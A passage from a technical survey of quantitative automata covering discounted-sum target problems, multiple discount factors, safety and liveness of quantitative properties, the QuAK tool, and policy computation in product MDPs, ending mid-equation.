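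This does not settle the comparison of automata with λ of at least 1/2, because an automaton can restrict the order of the weights. If λ = 2/3 and every second weight must be 0, the free weights have an effective discount factor of 4/9, which is below 1/2. The same difficulty arises at the robot's factor of 0.9, because an automaton with a cycle of seven states can count only every seventh label, and 0.9⁷ is about 0.478. Strict universality at λ = 0.9 is therefore at least as hard as the target problem at λ = 0.9⁷.

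### Solutions that eventually repeat

For any rational λ and any finite set of rational weights, an algorithm can decide in polynomial space whether a target has an eventually periodic solution. This holds even if the solution must also satisfy an ω-regular condition, such as "from some point on, every second weight is 0".

*The Target Discounted-Sum Problem* illustrates the method with λ = 2/3, the weights 0, 1 and 2, and the target 12/5. Here d = 3/2, and a gap is out of range if it is below 0 or above 6. Each entry below gives the next gap:

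| Gap | Weight 0 | Weight 1 | Weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12/5 | 18/5 | 21/10 | 3/5 |
| 18/5 | 27/5 | 39/10 | 12/5 |
| 3/5 | 9/10 | −3/5, out of range | −21/10, out of range |
| 27/5 | 81/10, out of range | 33/5, out of range | 51/10 |

The entries with denominator 10 cannot lead to a repeating solution because their denominators double at every further step, as in the earlier example with d = 3/2. The algorithm discards these entries and those that are out of range.

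Only two transitions then remain on a cycle. Weight 0 leads from 12/5 to 18/5, and weight 2 leads back. The solution is 0, 2, 0, 2, …, which sums to (4/3)/(1 − 4/9) = 12/5 and meets the condition that every second weight is eventually 0.

This is the only eventually periodic solution, but others exist. Starting with 1 leaves a gap of 21/10, and these weights can produce every number from 0 to 6, so some solution starts with 1. The gaps in any such solution never repeat. An algorithm that searches only for eventually periodic solutions can therefore miss solutions, particularly when a further condition rules out the eventually periodic ones.

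The finite search also covers two other cases completely. When λ = 1/n for a whole number n, only finitely many gaps are in range, so any solution must reach some gap more than once, and one can turn it into a repeating solution.

Adding infinitely many 0s to the end of a finite sequence makes it eventually periodic without changing its discounted sum. The algorithm therefore adds 0 to the available weights, if necessary, and requires the sequence to end in added 0s. This decides the finite problem for every rational λ, again with polynomial memory.

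### What the solved cases settle for automata

The finite version helps with functional automata, whose accepting runs on a history all have the same value. Some finite history therefore scores exactly t if and only if some accepting path has discounted sum t. The transitions provide the weights, and the regular condition requires them to form an accepting path.

This argument fails for nondeterministic automata in general, because a history with a run of value t may also have a run with a higher value, so its score need not be t. The algorithm would have to consider all the runs on a history together.

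An algorithm can use the exact-value test to decide strict comparisons of functional automata over finite histories. Earlier work gave a polynomial-time test of whether B always scores at least as high as A. To check that B always scores strictly higher, the algorithm must also rule out ties. It can do this by building a functional automaton for the difference between the scores and checking whether any history gives it the value 0. Strict inclusion and strict universality are therefore in PSPACE for functional automata.

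The November 2025 revision of *The Target Discounted-Sum Problem* corrects three theorems from the 2015 version, on eventually periodic solutions, finite sequences and the exact-value problem for automata. The revised exact-value theorem covers functional automata, including deterministic ones, and the paper explains why the proof does not extend to all nondeterministic automata.

There is also a partial result for nondeterministic automata on infinite histories, where universality is decidable if no sequence of the automaton's weights can sum to the threshold. Every search for such a sequence then fails after finitely many steps, and because each step has only finitely many choices, a single length limit holds for all searches. Once a run reaches that limit, later weights cannot change whether it finishes above or below the threshold.

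The threshold 1/2 is an example for λ = 2/5 and weights 0 and 1. After the twelve digits listed earlier, one more digit settles the comparison, and any other sequence settles it sooner. One can therefore decide universality at 1/2 for any automaton with these weights and this discount factor, however many states it has, by checking all runs on the first 13 labels.

### When chance generates the sequence

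When a finite Markov chain generates the sequence, Bertrand, Ghorpade and colleagues (2026) can compute the probability of hitting the target because sequences with infinitely many different gaps contribute nothing to it.

The proof of this fact starts with chains in which every state can reach every other. In such a chain, either the probability of hitting a target is zero or every possible sequence hits it. To see why, let p be the highest probability of an exact hit over all states and targets, and suppose that p is positive. Choose a state and a target x that attain p. After a few steps, the probability of still hitting x depends on where the chain has gone, but it cannot exceed p. These probabilities average to p, so each of them equals p.

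Now suppose that some sequence from the chosen state has a sum different from x. After n steps, its remaining sum differs from the gap to x by dⁿ times the original difference, which grows without limit. But the gap must stay within the range of possible sums, because the chain still has a positive probability of producing it. The remaining sum lies in the same range, so their difference is bounded. This is a contradiction, so every sequence from that state must have the sum x.

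If every sequence from a given state has the same sum, the gap depends only on the state, so a finite chain has only finitely many gaps. With probability 1, a general finite chain enters a group of states that can all reach one another and that it cannot leave. The steps before that add only finitely many gaps.

Suppose λ = 2/3 and the robot delivers or idles at the first step with equal probability. If it delivers, it then alternates between idling and delivering forever, which gives a score of 1/(1 − 4/9) = 9/5. If it idles, it tosses a fair coin at every later step to decide whether to deliver or idle. Some of the resulting histories also score exactly 9/5, but their combined probability is zero. The robot therefore scores exactly 9/5 with probability 1/2, and no other score has a positive probability.

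To compute the probability in general, let λ = p/q and t = a/b in lowest terms, and let μ be the largest absolute weight. Every gap that can occur in a sequence with finitely many gaps is a multiple of 1/(bp). A deterministic automaton can track these gaps using on the order of bq²μ states, and reject a sequence when its gap leaves the permitted set. The algorithm combines this automaton with the Markov chain and computes the probability that the automaton never rejects. Its running time is pseudo-polynomial in b, q and μ.

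Some exact score has a positive probability exactly when the chain can reach a group of states that it cannot leave and in which some state has equal minimum and maximum sums. One can check this in polynomial time without knowing the target in advance. In the example, the alternating part of the chain meets this condition and the coin-tossing part does not.

### Policies and games with an exact target

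For MDPs, Bertrand and colleagues show how to find a policy that maximizes the probability of hitting the target among finite-memory policies. The policy makes no random choices and needs only on the order of bq²μ memory states. They can also compute the lowest probability of hitting the target over all policies, including those with infinite memory.

Computing the highest probability of hitting the target over all policies remains an open problem. In a one-state MDP where the agent chooses freely between the weights, the agent can hit the target with probability 1 exactly when the target problem has a solution. A general algorithm for finding the best policy would therefore solve the target problem.

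In the earlier example where only infinite memory succeeds, the agent chooses a weight of 0 or 1 at every step, with λ = 2/3 and a target of 3/2. Some sequence of weights hits the target because λ is at least 1/2. Choosing 1 whenever the gap is at least 1 gives one such sequence, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, …, and a policy that follows it always succeeds. But the denominators of the gaps again double at every step, whatever weights the agent chooses, so every sequence that hits the target has infinitely many different gaps. A finite-memory policy therefore hits the target with probability 0, even if it makes random choices.

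The contrast depends on requiring an exact score. A finite-memory policy can follow the correct sequence for 20 steps and then choose 0 forever, and its score will be within 0.001 of the target. This error matters only if the agent's objective distinguishes an exact score from a very close one.

The results also extend to games in which an opponent tries to prevent an exact hit. Hunter and Raskin introduced the version without chance moves in 2014 and left open how to solve it. Bertrand and colleagues solve it in pseudo-polynomial time for a player with finite memory, even if the opponent may use infinite memory. If the game includes chance moves, the player's best guaranteed probability of an exact hit is still computable. Deciding whether this probability exceeds a given rational number is in NP ∩ coNP when b, q and μ are written in unary.

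## What happens when different rewards are discounted at different rates?

When an agent's goals have different discount factors, the combined reward generally must depend on the history, even if the reward for each goal does not. The discount factor can also vary within one automaton, from transition to transition. No algorithm can compare such automata in general, even if all their bases are whole numbers. Comparison is possible if each automaton has a single whole-number base, or if both follow the same rule that sets the base from the history so far.

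### An agent that keeps postponing its work

Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, describes an agent that chooses between work and play at every step. Play has a reward of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.5. Work has a reward of 0.3 and a discount factor of 0.9, because its benefits last. Adding the two discounted sums gives these values:

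| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 0.5/(1 − 0.5) = 1.00 |
| Always work | 0.3/(1 − 0.9) = 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.5 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.75 + 0.81 × 3 = 3.18 |

The agent therefore plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. The next day it faces the same choice with the same values, so it plays again. It ends up playing forever, which is the worst of the four plans.

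Pitis proves that no Markovian reward avoids this problem if the combined preferences must meet three main conditions. The agent must maximise expected value, and it must be indifferent between two plans that are equally good under every goal. It must also be dynamically consistent, which means it ranks tomorrow's plans the same way today as it will tomorrow. A theorem of the economist John Harsanyi implies that the first two conditions make the combined value a weighted sum of the goals' values, up to a constant.

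Two plans for tomorrow may be equally good for play but differ by Δ for work. If work has weight w, their combined values differ by wΔ tomorrow and by 0.9wΔ today, so the combined discount factor must be 0.9. By the same reasoning, if two plans differ only for play, the combined discount factor must be 0.5. The contradiction disappears if both goals have the same discount factor.

Pitis solves this by letting the weights depend on the history. After each step, the agent multiplies each goal's weight by that goal's discount factor and divides it by the combined factor. If the combined factor is 0.9, the weight of work stays at 1, while the weight of play shrinks by a factor of 5/9 per step. Play then earns 0.5 at step 0, 0.28 at step 1 and 0.15 at step 2, while work always earns 0.3. The agent therefore plays once and then works forever, as planned. Pitis treats the choice of the combined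 factor as an open normative question.

This solution adds just one number per goal to the agent's state, but that number can take infinitely many values. No finite reward machine can compute the combined value exactly, whatever its discount factor λ. Suppose one could. Because it has finitely many states, it must be in the same state after m steps of work as after n, for some m < n. From m to n, the difference in value between any two continuations must then shrink by the same factor, λⁿ⁻ᵐ. "Play once, then always work" and "work once, then always play" have the same play value, so their difference comes from work alone and shrinks by a factor of 0.9ⁿ⁻ᵐ. But replacing the next step of work with play changes the total by 0.5 × 0.5ⁿ − 0.3 × 0.9ⁿ, which shrinks by a different factor.

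A close approximation needs little memory. A reward machine with eleven states can count the first ten steps, give the shrinking reward for play during those steps, and give no reward for play afterwards. With λ = 0.9, its error is at most 0.5¹⁰, which is less than 0.001.

Dynamic consistency also has a drawback, because the agent keeps following its step-0 preferences even if its users change their minds. Pitis therefore proposes "historical discounting", which mixes the inherited weights with current preferences in proportions η and 1 − η. In one example, the preferences shift over ten steps towards playing once every ten steps. With η = 0.9, the agent plays once, works for 14 steps and then plays every ten steps. Judged by the step-0 preferences, this schedule scores 3.105, compared with 3.200 for full consistency (η = 1) and 2.635 when the agent follows only its current preferences at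 each step (η = 0).

### A discount factor on every transition

A single objective may also need several discount factors, for example when interest rates change. Boker and Hefetz (2023), in *Discounted-Sum Automata with Multiple Discount Factors*, study automata in which every transition has both a weight and a base. A run with weights v₀, v₁, v₂, … and bases ρ₀, ρ₁, ρ₂, … has the value

v₀ + v₁/ρ₀ + v₂/(ρ₀ρ₁) + v₃/(ρ₀ρ₁ρ₂) + …

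In one example, a run on the finite history a, a, b has weights 1, 1/2 and 2, and its first two transitions have bases 3 and 2. Its value is 1 + (1/2)/3 + 2/(3 × 2) = 3/2. The base of the last transition would affect only later weights.

Even if all bases are whole numbers, some of these automata have no deterministic equivalent, and the class is not closed under addition. Suppose a robot idles for n steps and pays a fee of 1 on its first delivery. An automaton with base 2 charges the fee only if n is odd, and another with base 3 only if n is even. The two scores sum to −1/2ⁿ for odd n and −1/3ⁿ for even n.

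No automaton with whole-number bases can compute this sum, even with nondeterminism. Let P be the product of the bases along its best run after an even number n of idle steps. The score −1/3ⁿ is a fraction whose denominator is at most a constant times P, so P must be at least a constant times 3ⁿ. But one more idle step must lower the score to −1/2ⁿ⁺¹. One step can lower the score that much only if P is at most a constant times 2ⁿ, which contradicts the first bound when n is large.

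### How a discounted sum can count

The undecidability proof for undiscounted sums uses the total weight of a run as a counter. Discounting seems to rule this out, because a later decrease cannot cancel an earlier increase of the same size. With base 2, a weight of −1 at step 10 cancels less than a thousandth of a weight of 1 at step 0.

Boker and Hefetz store the count in the product of the bases instead. If every transition with base ρ has the weight (ρ − 1)/ρ, the total after any finite number of steps is

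1 − 1/P

where P is the product of all the bases so far. The next transition adds (ρ − 1)/(ρP), which changes the total to 1 − 1/(ρP), so the formula continues to hold.

The order of the steps therefore does not change the total. A step with base 5 has weight 0.8 and a step with base 4 has weight 0.75. Taking base 5 first gives 0.8 + 0.75/5 = 0.95 = 1 − 1/20, and taking base 4 first gives 0.75 + 0.8/4, which is also 0.95. This method needs several bases, because with a single base d the product of the bases after n steps is dⁿ, whatever the labels were.

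Boker and Hefetz take the infimum over runs. Reversing the sign of every weight translates their proof into the supremum convention. The total is then 1/P − 1, so a run with a smaller product P scores higher.

### Why comparison is undecidable

As in the proof for undiscounted sums, a history is a claimed record of the commands of a two-counter machine M. A deterministic automaton A uses these bases:

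| Command | Counter x | Counter y |
|---|---|---|
| Increase | 5 | 7 |
| Decrease | 4 | 6 |

Jumps and halts have base 15. A nondeterministic automaton B again chooses between gadgets for the different kinds of error. All gadgets use base 16 for a halt, so B scores slightly lower than A if it finds no error. All weights after the halt are 0.

The command checker uses A's bases until a command does not fit M's program. From that command on, the checker's weights are 0, while A continues to lose. For finite histories, another gadget does the same at the last label if the halt command is missing.

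The remaining gadgets check the counters by changing some of the bases. For x, let c be its value at the jump in question:

| Gadget | Bases for x | Product before the halt, relative to A's |
|---|---|---|
| Surplus checker | increase 4, decrease 5 | (4/5)^(increases − decreases) |
| Deficit checker | increase 10, decrease 2 | 2^(increases − decreases) |
| Zero-jump checker | increase 4, decrease 5 before the jump, then as in A | (4/5)^c |
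| Positive-jump checker | first increase 4, then as in A until the jump, then increase 4, decrease 5 | (5/4)^(c − 1) |

The surplus and deficit checkers detect a counter that does not end at 0. The zero-jump checker gains on A exactly when the history takes a jump meant for c = 0 while c is positive.

The positive-jump checker must detect when a jump that requires c to be positive is taken with c equal to 0. At the first increase, it reduces the product to 4/5 of A's. If x ends at 0, there are c more decreases than increases after the jump, so swapping the bases after the jump multiplies the product by (5/4)^c. The checker therefore gains only if c is 0. If no increase has occurred before the false jump, the checker instead sets all later weights to 0.

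For y, the bases 7 and 6 replace 5 and 4, and 14 and 3 replace 10 and 2. Every counter error reduces the product to at most 6/7 of A's, while halting multiplies it by only 16/15. The gadget that finds the error therefore still ends ahead of A.

The machine in the earlier example increases x once and counts back down. For the false history "increase x, go to 5, halt", A's product is 5 × 15 × 15 = 1,125. The zero-jump checker's product is 4 × 15 × 16 = 960, so B scores higher. For the correct history, A's product is 1,012,500 and no gadget has a product below 1,080,000, so A scores higher.

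On infinite histories that never halt, A's total tends to −1, and B can always score at least as high. B therefore scores at least as high as A on every history exactly when M does not halt with both counters at 0, so inclusion is undecidable. Equivalence is also undecidable, for the same reason as with undiscounted sums. Whether B always scores strictly higher is undecidable for finite histories but remains an open question for infinite ones, where a false record that never halts can produce a tie.

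Even for two deterministic automata with one state each, no algorithm can decide in general whether some finite history gets the same score from both. Suppose label 1 has weight 0.12 and base 100, and label 2 has weight 0.3 and base 10. The history 1, 2 scores 0.12 + 0.3/100 = 0.123, so each label appends its own string of digits. The two automata tie if their strings form the same text when joined in the order of the labels. Deciding whether this can happen is Post's correspondence problem, which is undecidable.

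### Tidy automata

The undecidability proof relies on runs that apply different bases to the same label at the same step. Boker and Hefetz call an automaton with whole-number bases "tidy" if the base at each step depends only on the labels read so far, including the current one, which rules out such runs. For instance, the base may depend on the current label or alternate between 2 and 3. The automaton with the run of value 3/2 is not tidy, because it can read its first a with base 2 or base 3.

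Tidy automata have deterministic equivalents. The construction is the same as for a single whole-number base, except that it multiplies each run difference by the base of the current step. All runs share this base, so one number per state is still enough, and the number of recoverable differences remains finite.

In the two-ward example, suppose the first delivery goes to ward a and has base 3. Ward b then trails by 3, but it can gain at most 2 even if all later bases are 2, so the construction can drop ward b.

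For any fixed rule that sets the bases, tidy automata are closed under minimum, maximum, addition and subtraction. Checking nonemptiness takes polynomial time. Checking universality, inclusion and equivalence takes polynomial space, even if the weights are written in binary. The comparator method for a single base needs weights written in unary.

Every deterministic automaton with whole-number bases is tidy, because it has only one run per history. Tidy automata can express exactly what deterministic ones can, although they may be much smaller. An algorithm can test whether an automaton is tidy in quadratic time by running two copies of it side by side and checking whether the same history can lead them to transitions with different bases.

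### Comparing automata with two different bases

*On the Comparison of Discounted-Sum Automata with Multiple Discount Factors* (Boker and Hefetz, 2023) gives an algorithm for deciding whether A is included in B when each automaton uses a single rational base, even if the two bases differ. A may be nondeterministic, but B must be deterministic. The algorithm computes the largest value of A − B, so it can also decide whether B always scores strictly higher than A.

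Suppose A gives 1 for each delivery with base 2, and B gives 4/3 for each delivery with base 3. Missing a delivery at step k costs A 1/2ᵏ, while B's score from step k onwards can vary by at most 2/3ᵏ. From k = 2, A's loss always outweighs any possible change in B's score. A history that maximises A − B must therefore deliver at every step from step 2 onwards, which leaves only four histories to check:

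| First two steps | A − B |
|---|---|
| idle, idle | 5/18 |
| idle, deliver | 1/3 |
| deliver, idle | −1/18 |
| deliver, deliver | 0 |

The largest difference is 1/3, so inclusion fails.

In general, the algorithm tries all runs up to some step k, after which the automaton with the smaller base takes priority. If A has priority, the algorithm considers only the continuations that are best for A and chooses the one with the lowest score in B. If B has priority, the algorithm first minimises B's score and then maximises A's. The algorithm uses polynomial memory if the input gives the bases in unary. Bases that are very close together require a large k.

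B must be deterministic for the same reason as in the product test for a shared base. If B is nondeterministic but has a whole-number base, the algorithm can determinize it first. Inclusion and equivalence are therefore decidable for any two automata that each have a single whole-number base, though the algorithm may need exponential memory. For nondeterministic automata with other rational bases, it is an open question whether comparison is decidable, even if both have the same base.

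### Irrational bases

*Discounted-Sum Automata with Real-Valued Discount Factors* (Boker, 2024) extends the theory to irrational bases. If every automaton with a given base has a deterministic equivalent, the base must be a Pisot number. A Pisot number is greater than 1 and solves a polynomial equation with integer coefficients and leading coefficient 1. The other solutions of the simplest such equation all have absolute value below 1. The only rational Pisot numbers are the integers from 2 upwards, which agrees with the earlier result for rational bases.

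The golden ratio φ ≈ 1.618 is a Pisot number that solves x² = x + 1, whose other solution is about −0.618. With base φ and whole-number weights, every run difference has the form a + bφ for whole numbers a and b. Replacing φ with the other solution gives a second number, which also stays bounded because each step multiplies it by about −0.618. Only finitely many pairs of a and b keep both numbers within fixed bounds, so only finitely many differences are recoverable and determinization succeeds. For example, if one run trails by φ and then gains 1, the new difference is φ(φ − 1) = 1.

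## What does a finite piece of history reveal about the final score?

A monitor observes only a finite part of a running agent's history, but the final score depends on all of it. With a discounted sum, the steps so far confine the final score to an interval that shrinks towards a single number as the run continues. With a limit average, the steps so far affect the final score only by determining which states the automaton can now be in. Sometimes this lets the monitor rule out certain averages, but often it cannot rule out any.

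### Safety, co-safety and liveness

Computer scientists divide many accept-or-reject requirements into safety and liveness. If a history violates a safety requirement, such as "never enter the laboratory", some finite prefix proves the violation. A liveness requirement, such as "deliver infinitely often", can still be met after any finite prefix. *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata* (Boker, Henzinger and colleagues, 2023) extends both ideas to scores by considering claims of the form "this history scores at least v".

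For a quantitative language L, let top(u) be the supremum of the scores L assigns to histories that start with the finite prefix u. The prefix u refutes the claim that the final score is at least v if top(u) < v.

- L is safe if some finite prefix refutes every false claim "at least v". In other words, whenever L(w) < v, some prefix u of w has top(u) < v.
- L is co-safe if the same holds for false claims "at most v". Whenever L(w) > v, the lowest score still possible after some prefix of w is above v.
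- L is live if every history that scores below the highest value of L has some false claim "at least v" that none of its prefixes refutes.

Response times illustrate all three. The minimum response time is safe, because a single response within three steps refutes the claim that the minimum is at least five. The maximum response time is co-safe, because a single response that takes eight steps refutes the claim that the maximum is at most five. The average response time is live, and no prefix refutes a lower or an upper bound on it, because a request that never receives a response would make the average infinite, and immediate responses after the prefix would bring it to 0.

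The safety closure of L gives each history w the value

SafetyCl(w) = inf { top(u) : u is a finite prefix of w }

which is the best value that stays within reach at every point along w. The closure is never below L, and the two are equal on every history exactly when L is safe. For all the automata considered here, L is live exactly when its closure gives every history the highest value of L. This means that no prefix ever puts the top score out of reach.

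### How fast a discounted sum settles

Suppose the one-state robot automaton has collected a discounted sum of S after n steps. The remaining weights are all 0 or 1, so the final score lies between

S and S + λⁿ/(1 − λ).

For the history H1, in which the robot delivers at every second step, the bounds at λ = 0.9 are:

| Steps seen | Lowest possible score | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
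| 10 | 3.43 | 6.91 |
| 20 | 4.62 | 5.84 |
| 50 | 5.24 | 5.29 |

The final score is 5.26. The first 29 steps rule out a final score of 5 or less, and the first 30 rule out one of 5.5 or more.

The width of the interval depends only on n, so one can calculate in advance how long to watch. At λ = 0.9, any history's score is known to within 0.01 after 66 steps. At λ = 0.99, this takes 917 steps.

For a nondeterministic automaton, let P(q) be the highest discounted sum of any run that reads the prefix and ends in state q, and let T(q) be the highest score obtainable from q. After a prefix of length n, the best score still reachable is the largest value of P(q) + λⁿT(q) over all states q. Boker and colleagues show that every discounted-sum automaton is both safe and co-safe.

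Exact ties remain unresolved, as they do in comparisons between automata. H1 scores exactly 100/19, but no prefix of it confirms a score of at least 100/19, because the robot could idle forever afterwards and finish below that value.

### What a limit average leaves open

After a million idle steps, the robot's limit average can still be anything from 0 to 1. In any strongly connected automaton, the highest reachable average is the same after every prefix, so the automaton's score is live. If the automaton is also deterministic, the lowest reachable average is the same after every prefix too.

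Irreversible moves can change these bounds. Once the robot from the earlier example switches permanently to premium mode, its average can no longer fall below 0.8, which refutes the claim that the average is at most 0.7.

Some limit-average automata are safe. For example, an automaton can give every step weight 1 until the robot first enters the laboratory and weight 0 from then on. A history then scores 0 if the robot ever enters and 1 otherwise, so entry refutes every claim that the score is above 0. The reverse automaton, which gives weight 1 only after a task is complete, is live because the robot can always still complete the task.

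### Separating past commitments from long-run behaviour

In an example from Chalupa and colleagues, a limit-average automaton measures the power consumption of a device with two modes, where starting in high-power mode is irreversible. The device reaches its highest possible average, 6, when the label "hi" repeats forever. When "lo" repeats forever, the average is 2 but the safety closure is 4. Some prefix of this sequence therefore refutes the claim that the average is at least 5, but no prefix refutes the claim that it is at least 3, even though that claim is also false.

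A deterministic automaton with three states is enough to reproduce these values:

| State | lo | hi |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Low, 2 | High, 6 |
| Low | Low, 2 | Low, 4 |
| High | High, 3 | High, 6 |

After an initial "lo", the average can be at most 4, however long the device waits before it receives "hi".

Boker and colleagues prove that every quantitative language is the minimum of a safe part and a live part. The safe part is the safety closure. The live part equals the original score wherever that score is below the closure, and the highest possible value everywhere else. For the three-state automaton, this gives:

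| History | Score | Safe part | Live part |
|---|---|---|---|
| lo forever | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| lo, then hi forever | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| hi, then lo forever | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| hi forever | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The safe part depends only on the initial choice of mode, which a monitor can observe. The live part can still reach 6 after any prefix, because the device may receive "hi" forever from then on.

For limit averages, an algorithm can build automata for the safety and live parts in polynomial time. It builds the safety closure by replacing each transition's weight with the highest average reachable from the transition's target state. The live automaton contains a copy of the original automaton. It also contains a copy of a component's best cycle if that cycle achieves the highest average reachable from the component, and every weight in this copy is the overall maximum. A run can enter the copied cycle at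 any time, but if the history later leaves the cycle, the run ends up in a state with the lowest weight. The score is then determined by another run that stayed in the copy of the original.

This construction can make the live automaton nondeterministic even if the original is deterministic. It is an open question whether deterministic limit-average automata can always be decomposed into deterministic parts.

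### Why safety is decidable when equivalence is not

An automaton is safe exactly when it is equivalent to its safety closure. Equivalence is undecidable in general for nondeterministic limit-average automata, but Boker and colleagues show that this comparison is decidable because the closure's weights are eventually constant along each run. The weights settle because the highest reachable average can only fall along a run and takes finitely many values.

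This also makes the closure easy to determinize. The subset construction works if each transition emits the highest average reachable from any state in the new set, though the result may have exponentially many states.

The algorithm then runs the original automaton alongside the deterministic closure and subtracts the closure's weight at each step. This gives the correct limit inferior because the closure's weights are eventually constant, though subtracting step by step can give the wrong one in general. The original automaton is safe exactly when this product scores 0 on every history, so checking safety reduces to checking whether an automaton defines a constant function.

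For a limit-average automaton, the constant-function problem is the special case of universality in which the threshold is the automaton's highest score. In the counter-machine proof of undecidability, the threshold was 0 and the highest score was 1, so runs could make up for earlier losses. When the threshold is the highest score, no run can average more than the threshold in the long run, so a run can recover only a bounded amount.

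To use this fact, the algorithm subtracts the highest average from every weight and then applies a method from Johnson's shortest-path algorithm (1977). The method assigns an offset h(q) to each state q and changes the weight of each transition from p to q by h(q) − h(p), with the offsets chosen so that no weight remains positive. The offsets cancel along a path except at its two ends, so this step doesn't change limit averages.

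In the earlier automaton with a depot, a ward and a charger, the highest average is 7/3. Offsets of 0 for the depot, −5/3 for the ward and −1/3 for the charger give:

| Move | Weight | Minus 7/3 | With offsets | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depot to ward | 4 | 5/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Ward to depot | 0 | −7/3 | −2/3 | 1 |
| Ward to charger | 1 | −4/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Charger to depot | 2 | −1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Charger to charger | 1 | −4/3 | −4/3 | 1 |

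The last column replaces every loss with 1. This changes the size of the average loss but not whether it is zero. The result is a distance automaton, which assigns each finite word the smallest total loss of any run on it. A distance automaton is limited if there is a bound b that no word's value exceeds, and existing algorithms can decide whether it is limited in polynomial space.

The original automaton is constant exactly when the distance automaton is limited. If it is limited, there is a bound b such that every prefix of an infinite history has a run of total weight at most b. Because each state has finitely many successors, these runs yield an infinite run whose total weight is also at most b. That run's average loss is 0, so the history has the highest score.

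When the distance automaton is not limited, Boker and colleagues construct a history that scores below the maximum. They choose a finite word on which every run loses at least 1 and after which the automaton is still not limited, then repeat this from the set of states that the runs have reached. There are only finitely many such sets, so one of them recurs, and the words in between can repeat forever. If the longest word has m labels, every run loses at least 1/m per step on average. Infinite total loss on every run would not be enough, because a run that incurs losses only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on has an average loss of 0.

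Deciding whether an automaton defines a constant function is PSPACE-complete. Checking safety is PSPACE-hard, but the determinization step raises the upper bound to exponential space, which leaves a gap between the two bounds. Checking liveness is PSPACE-complete because it only requires checking whether the safety closure is constant.

Discounted sums allow a simpler test for constancy, even though the decidability of universality is open for them in general. The algorithm deletes every transition from q to q′ with weight x for which x + λT(q′) < T(q), since a run that takes it can no longer achieve T(q), the highest score possible from q. The automaton is constant exactly when the remaining transitions can read every finite word. A discounted-sum automaton is live only if it is constant, because it is always safe and only constant functions are both safe and live.

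### QuAK, a software tool for these questions

Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues (2024) present *QuAK*, which they describe as the first general software tool for quantitative automata. It handles Inf (the smallest weight in a run), Sup, LimInf, LimSup and both versions of the limit average. It can answer the four standard questions wherever an algorithm is known, check whether an automaton is safe, live or constant, and construct safety closures and monitors.

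To check inclusion of a LimSup automaton A in another, B, the standard method compares two Büchi automata for every possible score. QuAK instead searches once for an eventually periodic history on which A scores higher than B. It discards a candidate if another restricts B at least as much in the states its runs can reach and the weights they can collect. This is safe because if B scores high enough on the more restrictive candidate, it also does so on the discarded one. QuAK converts Inf, Sup and LimInf automata to LimSup automata first.

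The 2024 experiments used random automata because no standard benchmarks existed. To test inclusion, the researchers generated 100 automata with 2 to 32 states, two labels and weights from −10 to 10, then compared all 10,000 ordered pairs with a limit of 100 seconds per pair. The new algorithm was almost always faster than the standard one and often finished when the standard one timed out. Restricting part of the search to strongly connected components solved nearly 2,000 more cases within two seconds but slowed some others.

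The constant-function check did less well. QuAK replaces the distance automaton with a LimInf automaton and checks whether every history has a run that eventually avoids all losses. On 1,000 random limit-average automata with four labels and up to 100 states, many checks ran out of time. The checks that finished were on deterministic automata or on automata in which few transitions avoided a loss. Random automata may be easier or harder than specifications that people write, so these results are weak evidence of running times in practice.

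For monitoring, QuAK stores the highest and lowest scores reachable from each state of a deterministic automaton and looks them up as the labels arrive. In the three-state power example, an initial "lo" narrows the range of possible final scores from 2–6 to 2–4. For limit averages, QuAK can also report the running average, which does not bound the final score.

The researchers used the running average to measure how smoothly a controller steered a simulated drone. The automaton had 441 states, one for each possible acceleration command, and each transition's weight was the distance between two successive commands. With moderate random deviations in the commands, smoothing the trajectory reduced the average from 12.83 to 0.15 and energy consumption from 9.95 to 3.40. With larger deviations, the average fell from 15.97 to 0.82. Each figure is the mean of only three simulations.

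Chalupa and colleagues' improved 2025 version also decomposes nondeterministic automata and returns witnesses, which are eventually periodic histories that explain an answer. For the two-mode device, it reports that the automaton is not safe and returns "lo" repeated forever, a history whose value is 2 but whose safety closure is 4. Neither version supports discounted sums, which both papers list as future work.

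## How does an agent compute or learn a policy that scores well?

If the automaton is deterministic, the agent can track the automaton's state alongside the environment's state. The score then becomes an ordinary reward, and standard algorithms find an optimal policy in polynomial time when the agent has a model of the environment. Without a model, the agent can still learn a near-optimal policy for a discounted sum from a number of samples fixed in advance. No such number exists for a limit average unless the agent also has some information about the environment's transition probabilities.

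### The product of an environment and an automaton

Suppose the environment has two states, a depot and a ward. At the depot, the robot can go to the ward (label i) or try to load a parcel, which succeeds with probability 1/2 (label p for success, i for failure). At the ward, its only action is to make a delivery stop and return to the depot (label d). The automaton is the earlier one with states "empty" and "loaded", in which d has weight 1 in "loaded" and 0 in "empty".

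The same step at the ward earns 1 or 0, depending on whether the robot loaded a parcel beforehand. In the product, each state is a pair of an environment state and an automaton state:

| Product state | Action | Next product state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot, empty | load | depot, loaded or depot, empty (1/2 each) | 0 |
| Depot, empty | go | ward, empty | 0 |
| Depot, loaded | load | depot, loaded | 0 |
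| Depot, loaded | go | ward, loaded | 0 |
| Ward, loaded | deliver | depot, empty | 1 |
| Ward, empty | deliver | depot, empty | 0 |

The product of the environment and the automaton moves from (s, q) to (s′, q′) with the probability that the environment moves from s to s′, where q′ is the state the automaton enters when it reads that transition's label. The reward is the weight of the automaton's transition. This reward depends only on the current pair, the action and the next pair, so the product is an ordinary MDP with at most |S| × |Q| states.

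The best policy loads when the robot is empty and goes when it is loaded. Loading takes two attempts on average, and the trip takes two more steps, so the robot earns 1 every four steps. A policy that depends only on the robot's position must act the same at the depot whether the robot is empty or loaded. Always loading or always going earns nothing. The best such policy tries to load with probability 2/3 at each step there and averages only 1/8 per step.

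### Planning with a known environment

For a discounted sum, the optimal value V(x) of each product state x satisfies

V(x) = max over actions a of the expected value of r + λV(x′)

where r is the reward and x′ the next state. At λ = 0.9, the values are 2.18 for (depot, empty), 2.67 for (depot, loaded), 2.96 for (ward, loaded) and 1.96 for (ward, empty).

For an average, the corresponding equation is

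g + h(x) = max over actions a of the expected value of r + h(x′)

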